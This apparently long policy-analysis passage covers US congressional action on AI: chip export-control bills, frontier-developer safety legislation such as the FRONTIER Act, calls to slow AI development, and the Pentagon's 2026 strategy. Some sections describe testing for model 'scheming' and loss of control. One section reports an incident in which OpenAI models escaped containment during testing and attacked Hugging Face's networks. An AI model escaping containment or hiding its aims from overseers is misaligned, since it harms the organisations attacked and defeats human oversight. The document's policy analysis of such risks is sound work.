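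The skeptic is right about what the law requires, but the report could still lead to further oversight, as happened with autonomous weapons. In the FY2024 act, Congress asked only for a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed its policy on these weapons. It added annual reports the next year and notices of waivers the year after. In June 2026 the Senate committee proposed detailed rules. Each reporting duty made it easier for members to see what the Pentagon was doing and to ask for more.

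Liang attributes the recent burst of Senate interest to unease about the Trump administration's changes to military AI policy. Members had a visible dispute to respond to and years of information to draw on. The AGI committee has so far produced no such dispute or information, and its most visible follow-up in Congress was a letter about China.

There is fairly good evidence that safety advocates influenced Section 1535, because Rounds introduced his bill after Mitre's testimony and the enacted text contains more about safety than the bill did. It is less clear that members accepted the argument that safety would help the United States compete with China, since a senator who only wanted to know how close China was to AGI would also have had good reason to vote for the committee.

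## Chip export controls: the GAIN AI Act and the 2026 Senate package

Many people who worry about AI safety want China to have fewer advanced chips, and by December 2026 Congress was close to passing strict export controls. Its first attempt, the GAIN AI Act, passed the Senate in October 2025 but was left out of the final defense act. Three tougher measures may well be in the next defense act. Their sponsors talk about supply, military power and winning the race, and almost never mention safety.

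### Two reasons for one policy

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. The US government therefore has more control over access to chips than over the spread of ideas.

Safety advocates hope that chip controls will give American companies time to be careful, as Beall argued to the House Select Committee. A company whose nearest Chinese rival is a year behind can spend three months testing a model and still be ahead. Projections that Alexander cited suggest that legal chip sales could erase most of the American advantage in new computing power.

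Controls could also limit the number of developers at the frontier. A safety agreement has to cover everyone who can build a dangerous system, and four companies under one government can reach an agreement more easily than a dozen companies under two governments.

China specialists have reasons to support chip export controls whether or not AI is dangerous. They want to protect the American economic lead and keep American chips from strengthening China's military. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) gives the military concern as the government's reason for limiting sales over the years, and addressing it was a main purpose of the October 2022 controls.

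China specialists and AI safety advocates can support the same bill for different reasons. China specialists would usually want American companies to extend the lead it protects, while safety advocates gain little unless someone uses part of that lead for testing, security or research. If safety had been Congress's reason, there should be some sign of it in the bills or in what their sponsors said.

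### How American buyers would have gone first

Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who later asked Hegseth about the AGI committee, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the FY2026 defense bill on September 2, 2025. GAIN stands for "Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence." Under their text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), a company that wanted a license to sell advanced AI chips to China would have had to certify that:

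1. It had published a notice of the planned sale, including the price and quantity.
2. It had given American buyers at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on the same terms, and had given them preference.
3. It had no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one, and did not expect the sale to cause a backlog or reduce production for Americans.
4. It was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

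The Commerce Department would have had to deny any application without this certification. The same rules would have applied to sales to other countries under a US arms embargo and to countries that host an embargoed country's military or intelligence facilities.

Suppose Nvidia had agreed to sell 20,000 chips to a Chinese cloud company. It would have posted the offer on a government website. If a university had then asked for 100 of the chips and a startup for 2,000, Nvidia would have had to serve both first. Even if no American customer had wanted those chips, Nvidia could not have made the sale while American customers were waiting for similar ones. Because demand for AI chips far exceeded supply, this backlog condition was much stricter than the right of first refusal.

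But the act would have been weakest if manufacturers had caught up with American demand, because Nvidia could then have met all four conditions and applied to sell China as many chips as it liked. Banks and Warren also wanted the department to refuse all licenses for the most powerful chips, but they put this in a "sense of Congress," a statement of opinion with no legal force. Someone trying to hold China back for safety reasons would probably have made that ban binding.

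The act's sense of Congress is about American innovation, long waits for chips and scarce production capacity. It doesn't mention dangerous AI or even the Chinese military. The sponsors' stated reasons fit this text. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that Banks called the act "simply an American first amendment" and that Warren said small businesses and startups should not have to wait behind China's technology giants.

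Advocates of AI safeguards spoke the same way. In MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "a badge of honor to put the U.S. first."

This was politically effective. Senate leaders put the act in a package of amendments they considered uncontroversial, and on October 9 the Senate passed the whole defense bill 77 to 20. That vote doesn't measure support for the chip provision alone. Moolenaar had drafted a matching House amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2025) published, but the House passed its defense bill without it.

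### The case for selling chips to China

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans that September to drop the act, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration wanted American chips to dominate world markets and had recently made deals to sell some to China. Sacks warned that China was quickly becoming less reliant on American chips. He thought the United States might lose the AI race to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, unless Washington eased its controls so that American companies could sell more widely.

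The argument about dependence is roughly that Chinese developers who buy Nvidia's chips also build their software around them, which makes it expensive to switch, and that their purchases fund Nvidia's next chip instead of Huawei's. On this view, if Washington stops the sales, Huawei gets the customers, revenue and experience, and it may eventually sell a complete Chinese alternative to the rest of the world.

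Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) made this argument and added three objections to how the act would work. A Chinese buyer who knew that an American buyer could take the chips at the last minute would offer less for them. Foreign chipmakers could read Nvidia's prices in its public notices. A company might also be held responsible for failing to predict a backlog, even if a supplier's factory caused it. These are good objections to a right of first refusal, but not to controls in general, since a simple ban would avoid all three problems.

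Brookings also argued that electricity was becoming a tighter limit on American AI than chips, and quoted Amazon and Microsoft executives who said something similar. If that was right, few American companies would have claimed the chips meant for China, and the act would have changed less than either side expected. But Brookings said in the same commentary that China was on a fast track to abundant energy. China could then run any chips it bought while American companies waited for power, so the sales would do more harm to the American lead.

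The dependence argument is also weaker if AI becomes decisive soon. Nvidia's hold on Chinese developers would bring benefits over many years, but a chip sold today can start training a model within months. Brookings was considering China's computing power a decade from now, while Clark expected extremely powerful AI by early 2027 and so had much less reason to care who would be selling chips in 2035.

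Chip buyers and sellers had different interests. Microsoft supported the act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to the news aggregator Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

### Congress dropped the act while the president loosened controls

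Negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the compromise defense bill they released on December 7, 2025. They kept limits on American investment in advanced technology in China, MeriTalk reported. Warren praised those limits for keeping the most sensitive technology in America.

Opposition from Nvidia and the White House probably explains why the chip provision fared worse than the restrictions on investment in China, which the Senate had also passed. The House's omission of the chip provision doesn't explain the difference, because according to Briefly, the House version left out the investment restrictions too. A safety rule would have faced the same opposition, but the chip provision was a purely competitive measure, with sponsors from both parties and an "America first" label. Its appeal to competition with China still wasn't enough to overcome an administration that had its own theory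 of how to compete.

Meanwhile, the administration was letting Nvidia sell more. In April 2025 it had begun requiring licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had made less powerful to satisfy earlier export rules. It reversed that decision within months, and by September it was considering sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to MacKenzie.

On December 8, the day after the defense bill came out, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, the best chip of the generation before Blackwell. Export rules rate chips by "total processing performance," which combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it handles. By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 scores almost 16,000, nearly seven times the H20's score. Banks and Warren had wanted the government to refuse licenses for any chip scoring 4,800 or more.

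Banks still claimed a partial victory. The Commerce Department issued a rule on H200 sales in January 2026, and the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says the rule incorporated the "core principles" of his GAIN AI Act. If so, the rule gave American buyers some of the priority he wanted, though it also gave China access to a much better chip than he wanted it to have.

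Few Chinese customers used that access. Nvidia said that the licenses it received in May had drawn little interest, and H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's technology. Reuters reported in November that they were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing outside China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December that he believed smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China.

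This is a problem for the dependence argument. One plausible explanation is that Beijing discouraged its companies from buying American chips openly. If so, permission to sell can't keep China dependent for long. Sacks's supporters could reply that Beijing had learned from years of American controls not to rely on American suppliers. Even if that is true, easing the controls did not quickly reverse Beijing's reluctance.

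### Three stronger bills

On July 14, 2026, Banks announced that the Senate's FY2027 defense bill would include his next measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act. Senators also planned to add the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). All three had bipartisan support and would go in through a manager's amendment, a large package that the bill's leaders assemble.

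| Bill | Lead senator | Main requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Jim Banks, Indiana Republican | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and conditions on weaker chips | Sales that Washington approves |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton, Arkansas Republican | Tracking of advanced chips after export, and reports of diversion or tampering | Smuggling |
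| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts, Nebraska Republican | Allied controls on chipmaking equipment for China, or American controls on the allies' companies | China's own chip production |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would go much further than the GAIN AI Act because it would ban exports of the best chips even if no American wanted them. Before licensing a weaker chip, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity or help unauthorized users get remote access. The USCC recommended a similar supply condition that November. Congress would also have 30 days to block a license, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

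Banks says the act "codifies" President Trump's own restrictions, but it would also stop the president from trading them away in talks with Beijing. In 2025 Banks had talked about American customers. By 2026 he was openly giving the China specialists' military reason, that the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority." The act would also require the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy." His office's summary describes no provision for using the lead to make AI safer.

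The Chip Security Act is closer to what safety researchers had asked for. Matheny and *Superintelligence Strategy* had both recommended controls built into chips. Tracking could also help countries verify an agreement to limit AI, because inspectors would need to know where the chips were. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. Safety research may have influenced this bill, since the recommendations came first, but the USCC had also proposed tracking, to catch smugglers.

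The MATCH Act addresses part of Sacks's objection. Huawei can replace Nvidia in China only if Chinese factories can make enough good chips, which requires foreign machines. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with Washington's. If they did not, American export rules would apply to their companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China. Faisal reports that negotiators have since softened the bill, so these companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from servicing them. Opponents of controls can make their usual argument against this bill too, since it gives China another reason to build its own machines.

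Industry groups opposed the package. In September, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to leave the tracking requirement out of the defense bill. They wrote that "merely creating the impression" of more government control over American technology would do harm, because foreign buyers would stop trusting it. One version of the argument that safety helps the United States compete is that buyers prefer reliable technology, and the groups used similar reasoning to oppose a security measure. Their concern is plausible, since a hospital in Brazil may not want a chip that reports to the US government. But on November 30 Nvidia said it would require many foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its own tracking software, which suggests that it expects customers to accept some monitoring.

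Roll Call, citing Axios, reported that Anthropic was a notable exception to the lobbying. In 2025 it had asked the Select Committee for stronger controls. It also had a commercial reason to want them, since it competes with Chinese developers and doesn't sell chips.

China's embassy condemned the package for "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. The complaint is weak evidence that controls help Huawei less than Sacks believes, because governments usually object to sanctions even when some of their own companies benefit.

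### The Commerce Department closes a gap

Congress was also considering a fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A company in Shanghai could use a chip in Malaysia remotely instead of importing one. The administration dealt with much of this problem itself through a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

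The rule applies to the chips, not the rental contract, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent company in China. The requirement also covers a data center that starts serving such customers later. Centers that already served them have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

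"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s, added up across a data center or a group of centers that work as one. A Chinese university could still rent a few hundred chips for research, but a company training a frontier model abroad would need far more than the rule allows without a license. The department now also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies there. It will take public comments until January 19, 2027.

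The export bureau, BIS, announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. The announcement came during a dispute in Washington over how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department had handled exports to China.

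BIS (2026) called the chips covered by the rule "super intelligence" chips and said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing limits. The announcement used the term for American technology that China should not be able to obtain indirectly, while Hendrycks and colleagues used it for something that could escape human control.

Safety advocates also lost something in the new rule. It formally repealed most of the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on worldwide chip exports, including the requirement for government permission to export certain AI model weights. Officials had not been enforcing the weight controls, so their repeal had no immediate effect. But the department gave up its control of weights while tightening its control of chips in the same document, although a copied model can be more dangerous than the chips used to train it.

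### Where the package stood in December

The defense bill had stalled before the election, so in September Senate Democrats used Xi Jinping's visit to Washington to demand votes on the chip measures. Schumer accused President Trump of negotiating away export controls. The White House answered that it had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history."

The measures' chances improved in November, after news reports raised national-security questions about Nvidia's leadership and one of its customers, a Singapore company that the government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was "a developing consensus" for limiting China's access. Reuters and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) both linked this to the events at Nvidia. But senators had chosen all three bills by July,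 before these reports, so the scandal can explain only why the bills became more likely to pass.

On December 3, Tim Scott, whose Banking Committee oversees export controls, supported the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal said Scott's approval was the last one needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put the measures in the defense bill. As of December 5, neither chamber had passed a final text containing them.

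The GAIN AI Act had already passed the full Senate when negotiators removed it, which is a reason for caution about the 2026 package. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that at least a couple of the measures had as much as a 65 percent chance of passing. Darrell West of Brookings thought President Trump would have to sign a defense bill that included them, because he wants the military spending and money for the war in Iran. The sponsors have little time, because control of Congress changes hands in January.

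Scott explained his position at a hearing with Huang the same day, saying there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that losing was not an option (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). By control he meant American dominance, and he didn't mention the possibility that nobody would be able to control the technology.

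Warren came closest to connecting chips with safety. She told the committee that the country needed "to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. But she then set regulation aside, saying that whatever people thought of it, no American she had met wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States. She had good reason to keep the two subjects apart, because her coalition on chips included Republicans who would oppose her on regulation. So even the senator who wanted both policies did not argue that chip controls would give American companies time to be careful.

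## Bills to bind frontier developers: from licensing to the FRONTIER Act

Congress has never passed a law requiring frontier developers in general to test their models, report accidents or accept outside checks. Four proposals between 2023 and 2026 would have imposed some of these requirements, and all four had backers in both parties. The first would have required developers to get a license. The most recent, the FRONTIER Act, would let them release models without permission unless the government determined that there was an emergency.

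| | Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | General-purpose models like GPT-4, and AI for high-risk uses | Training with at least 10^26 operations | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Training with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for richer developers |
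| Main duty | Get a license, test models, report incidents | Build in safeguards that officials would review | Take part in government testing before release | Publish test results, report incidents, hire auditors |
| Who enforces | A new independent body | A new Commerce Department office | The Energy Department | A Commerce under secretary, the Justice Department and state attorneys general |
| Penalty | Action by the new body, and private lawsuits | Fines | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order |
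| Use of China | A separate section on export controls | The title | Hostile states as possible users of AI weapons | None in the text; sponsors mention "adversaries" and leadership |

The figure 10^26 refers to a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips could perform that many in three months. President Biden's 2023 order used the same figure to determine which developers had to report to the government.

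### Licensing in 2023 and "dominance" in 2024

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework, a short outline rather than a bill, four months after Altman had asked their subcommittee for licensing. To keep its license, a developer would have had to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. Under a separate heading, the senators called for export controls and sanctions to keep China and Russia from getting advanced models and chips. They did not argue that licensing would help the United States compete.

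The framework got a hearing within days. At the hearing, Brad Smith of Microsoft supported licensing, while William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, warned that other countries would keep developing AI with or without American parts. The licensing plan never reached a vote.

In April 2024 the Utah Republican Mitt Romney, the Kansas Republican Jerry Moran, the Maine independent Angus King and Jack Reed published a plan for preventing "extreme" AI risks. That December the group, led by Romney, introduced a bill with a similar purpose but a different label, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Despite its title, the bill had very little to do with dominance. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review developers' safeguards against helping with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks.

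The new version kept the core sponsors and covered the same risks, so it is the closest thing to an experiment on whether a competitive label helps. It gained one sponsor, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, but we can't tell whether the label would have worked because the bill came so late. The senators introduced it on December 19, about two weeks before that Congress ended and Romney retired, so it had no real chance of a hearing or a vote.

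### Compulsory testing at the Energy Department

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that called for government testing instead of licensing. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, nobody could release a model above the threshold without taking part in an Energy Department program. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights if officials asked. The department would test for loss of control, for "scheming," in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it, and for use by hostile states or criminals. It would also give Congress options for permanent oversight, including nationalization if superintelligence seemed likely.

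The bill lists economic competitiveness, along with public safety, civil liberties and jobs, among the things AI could help or harm. Hawley argued for it by citing national security, civil liberties and workers. Neither senator tried very hard to show that testing would help beat China, and the bill conflicts directly with the worry about delay, because a developer could not sell its model until it had satisfied the department. The bill has not become law.

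### What the FRONTIER Act would require

In June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a long discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They turned part of it into a separate bill in July. Its text, in the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three groups:

- Any developer that trains a frontier model would publish a report when it releases the model, including the results of its tests for catastrophic risk. It would tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours.
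- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and report every three months on the risks of models it uses internally.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also hire an independent verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether its safeguards were good enough.

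The sponsors define "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The government would license the verifiers but not the developers. If a verifier found a company's safeguards inadequate, the company would have to respond in writing within 14 days and publish the findings, with redactions. It could face fines for refusing to hire a verifier or for withholding information. The bill does not set a fine for poor safeguards, though later regulations could require the company to fix some problems. Altman's 2023 proposal was much tougher, because a model that failed its tests could not have gone on sale.

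The exception is an emergency, in which the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Anyone who deliberately defied an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a developer on the same ground, so the bill would also limit the government's emergency power.

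Several details weaken the bill. The under secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing. The upper two groups also require both revenue and spending, so a company that spent $20 billion on a secret model and sold nothing would have only the lowest group's duties, most of which begin with a release or an incident. The schedule is also slow. If the bill had become law in January 2027, the largest companies would probably not have needed a verifier until mid-2028 or later.

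The FRONTIER Act also defines acceptable safety as requiring a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it doesn't define those benefits. A developer could argue that staying ahead of China is one of them, and anyone who thinks the country's survival depends on winning could use that argument to justify almost any risk. Although the bill never mentions China, this standard would let verifiers and regulators consider competition with China when they judge whether a model is acceptably safe.

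The definition of a developer covers anyone "operating in interstate or foreign commerce," regardless of nationality, so a Chinese company that sold a large enough model to Americans could have the same legal duties as an American one. That partly answers the complaint that safety rules burden only American companies, but a verifier would have trouble getting into a data center in China.

The sponsors talked about competition more freely in public. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Obernolte promised that the United States would remain the global leader in AI, and Trahan promised not to slow the innovation that keeps it competitive. Both were saying that the bill would do little harm to the American position. Only Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, made the stronger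 claim that guardrails are "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries."

### Preemption as the price

Companies accept federal duties more readily if they get relief from state laws in return. California and New York already require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and other states could add conflicting rules. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, is therefore the most valuable thing supporters of a federal framework can offer the industry.

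Republican leaders first tried to preempt state AI rules without putting federal safety rules in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium that would have done this. That November, House leaders tried to add preemption to the FY2026 NDAA. President Trump backed them and warned that China would easily catch up if companies faced 50 sets of state rules. Governors, state attorneys general and members of Congress from both parties objected, among them Hawley and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis. Negotiators left preemption out of the compromise text in December, and four days later the president signed an order for the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

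Invoking competition with China does not always prevail in Washington. In this case the argument was used to support deregulation, and the president and the House leadership backed it, but it still lost to people who wanted states to keep their power to protect children, workers and consumers.

The Great American AI Act offered federal duties in exchange for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have blocked state laws for three years and that a safety group complained it did too little about dangerous AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

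Before introducing the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan changed its terms, including dropping the three-year limit on preemption. On catastrophic risk, the bill would preempt state rules about what developers disclose, who audits them, and which incidents they report. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors, and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could ask for incident reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

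The lack of an expiry date may matter more than the narrower scope. An expiry date would have made Congress return to the subject, and safety advocates could have asked for stronger rules in exchange for renewal. If the federal rules became outdated, states could not fill the gap. It is also unclear whether the ban on states imposing "new substantive obligations" covers duties already in California's law, and a court would probably have to decide.

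Anthropic has also struggled with how far federal law should preempt state law. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), the company wanted preemption to be "surgical" and limited to the safety functions that a federal law covers. A draft bill from the company later leaked. In early December Amodei admitted that the draft's preemption clause was too broad and said federal rules should mainly set a minimum, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would set a maximum on its three subjects, so states could not require tougher audits.

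### The Hugging Face breach

The sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, the same week news broke that OpenAI models had escaped containment during routine testing and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Houchin cited the escape in her statement and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and another sponsor, called the situation a "four-alarm fire."

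The bill would have covered the breach, because it requires developers to report "loss of control" of a frontier model. But the report would be confidential. Apart from state attorneys general who had asked for such reports, outsiders might learn about the incident only from the under secretary's yearly summary, which would leave out names. The first summary would be due by January 1, 2028. The bill also would not require anyone to tell the company whose network the model attacked.

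The bill also would not tell developers how to keep a model contained. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* reports that Subramanyam said containment was "assumed in the bill" because outside experts would check, but that he wanted explicit guidelines added. He and colleagues had also asked OpenAI in an August 10 letter to disclose more about the breach. Hugging Face's policy manager, Ian Reynolds, supported standard rules for disclosing incidents.

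Subramanyam has identified a real gap, because an auditor who visits twice a year can check that a company follows its own procedures, but an escape may take only minutes. Specific rules, such as a ban on live internet access during tests of a model's hacking ability, would be easier to enforce than a general duty to manage risk. They would also become outdated faster, which is presumably why the sponsors left the details to regulators and verifiers.

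Subramanyam hoped for a markup in September and some progress by the end of the year. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on the bill since the day it was introduced, when the House sent it to two committees. The bill still had only its original six sponsors, three from each party. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that month that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor. There is no public sign that the House has voted on H.R. 9925 since.

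### Calls to slow down

While the bill was pending, AI companies and their employees began asking for more than it contained. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). Amodei had already written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that transparency laws and chip controls were "not enough." On September 12 he called for a slowdown, and Altman agreed within hours.

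Washington was unmoved, and two days later Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, wrote that consensus on federal regulation was "almost unimaginable this year." The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of September, but passing a law was harder. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that by October lawmakers and White House officials saw the current AI leaders as a "monumental political liability," which made the people with the best inside knowledge of the danger awkward allies for politicians.

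Amodei (2026) tried again on November 30 with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the labs, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and government influence over the overall pace. VandeHei and Allen (2026) explained in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or a release.

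The waiting period goes well beyond the FRONTIER Act, because it would apply even when nobody had found an emergency. It would also slow American companies in a race with China. Suppose an American company takes six months to build each generation of models and then has to wait two or three months more. A Chinese rival that kept to six months would gain two or three months per generation and erase a one-year lead in four to six generations.

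Amodei proposes slowing China too. He opposes a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," and wants to keep export controls while the United States works with China on safety. Beall made the same argument to the Select Committee in 2025, but sponsors of the chip bills have avoided it. The approach requires effective controls and a government willing to use its lead to proceed more cautiously, even when China seems to be catching up.

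Other companies made similar appeals that day. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and wanted developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Eighteen months earlier, Altman had told Cantwell that the country did not need government-backed standards.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out small ones. He argued that big labs with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses are now building. China does not appear in the part of his reply that VandeHei and Allen quote, and an objection about domestic competition had replaced the old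 one that rules would help a foreign rival.

The FRONTIER Act shows how a bill could meet much of this objection. Its verifiers would examine only companies with billions in revenue, so a startup would not pay for them. But the lowest group has no minimum revenue, and the computing power counted toward its threshold includes both the original training run and any fine-tuning a developer adds. On one reading, a small company that downloaded a frontier model and adapted it for a hospital would become a "frontier developer" and have to publish its own reports. Congress could fix that with a one-sentence exemption, but the exemption should have limits, because a small company can remove the safeguards from a powerful open model.

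The charge also deserves some weight for a reason shared by critics who want regulation. Karpf (2026) pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead can gain from a rule that keeps its competitors at their present distance. But Anthropic has also made some sacrifices without a law requiring them. Constantin (2026) reported, in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, that the company delayed training its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. The delay is good evidence that the company's worry is sincere, but it doesn't settle whether its preferred rules are the right ones, and Karpf concluded that the industry should have less say over the rules.

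*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. That description fits Washington better than the industry, given what OpenAI published the same day. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### Did incidents move Congress more than China did?

Incidents changed what members said about binding rules more than competition had. Romney's group put "dominance" in its title and gained one sponsor. After the Hugging Face breach, members wrote to OpenAI, and one of the bill's sponsors asked for stronger language, citing loss of control. In 2025 Clark had reassured the Select Committee that nobody had seen such behavior outside extreme experiments. A year later, members could cite an American model's attack on a company's networks.

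But work on the bill began before the breach. Obernolte and Trahan had released their draft seven weeks earlier, and other House members had proposed a reporting bill in June. The July text defines loss of control and deception in such detail that the sponsors had probably written most of those definitions before the news broke. The breach gave them a better argument for the bill and perhaps a chance to strengthen it.

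It did not get them a vote on the House floor. Competition with China did help bring three strict chip bills close to passage within months, and the reports about Nvidia helped them further. An incident seems to help most when members already agree on what to do about it. By November they mostly agreed on chips, but on frontier developers, even people alarmed by the same breach still disagreed about preemption, who should check the companies, and whether anyone should be able to make them wait.

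## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 the Pentagon's leaders decided to get new AI to the troops quickly, even if some of it did not behave as intended. Within weeks they were in open conflict with Anthropic because the company would not let them use its models for every legal purpose. Anthropic had told Congress that safety helps the United States compete.

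### Speed over "imperfect alignment"

Pete Hegseth set out the policy on January 9 in a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment, which usually means how well a system pursues the goals people intend.

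One argument for his claim is that AI companies release better models every few months, so a military that takes a year to approve one will fight with old software. Another is that troops learn what AI can do by using it, so an enemy that learns faster may build a lead. Annett and Giordano write in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has stressed that the department historically used too little AI.

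Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made that a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The chief digital and AI officer would rank projects by speed and impact. A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any non-statutory requirement. Hegseth also told officials to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation. The list ended with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding," which gave testers reason to worry, though he may have meant only that tests should be easier to arrange.

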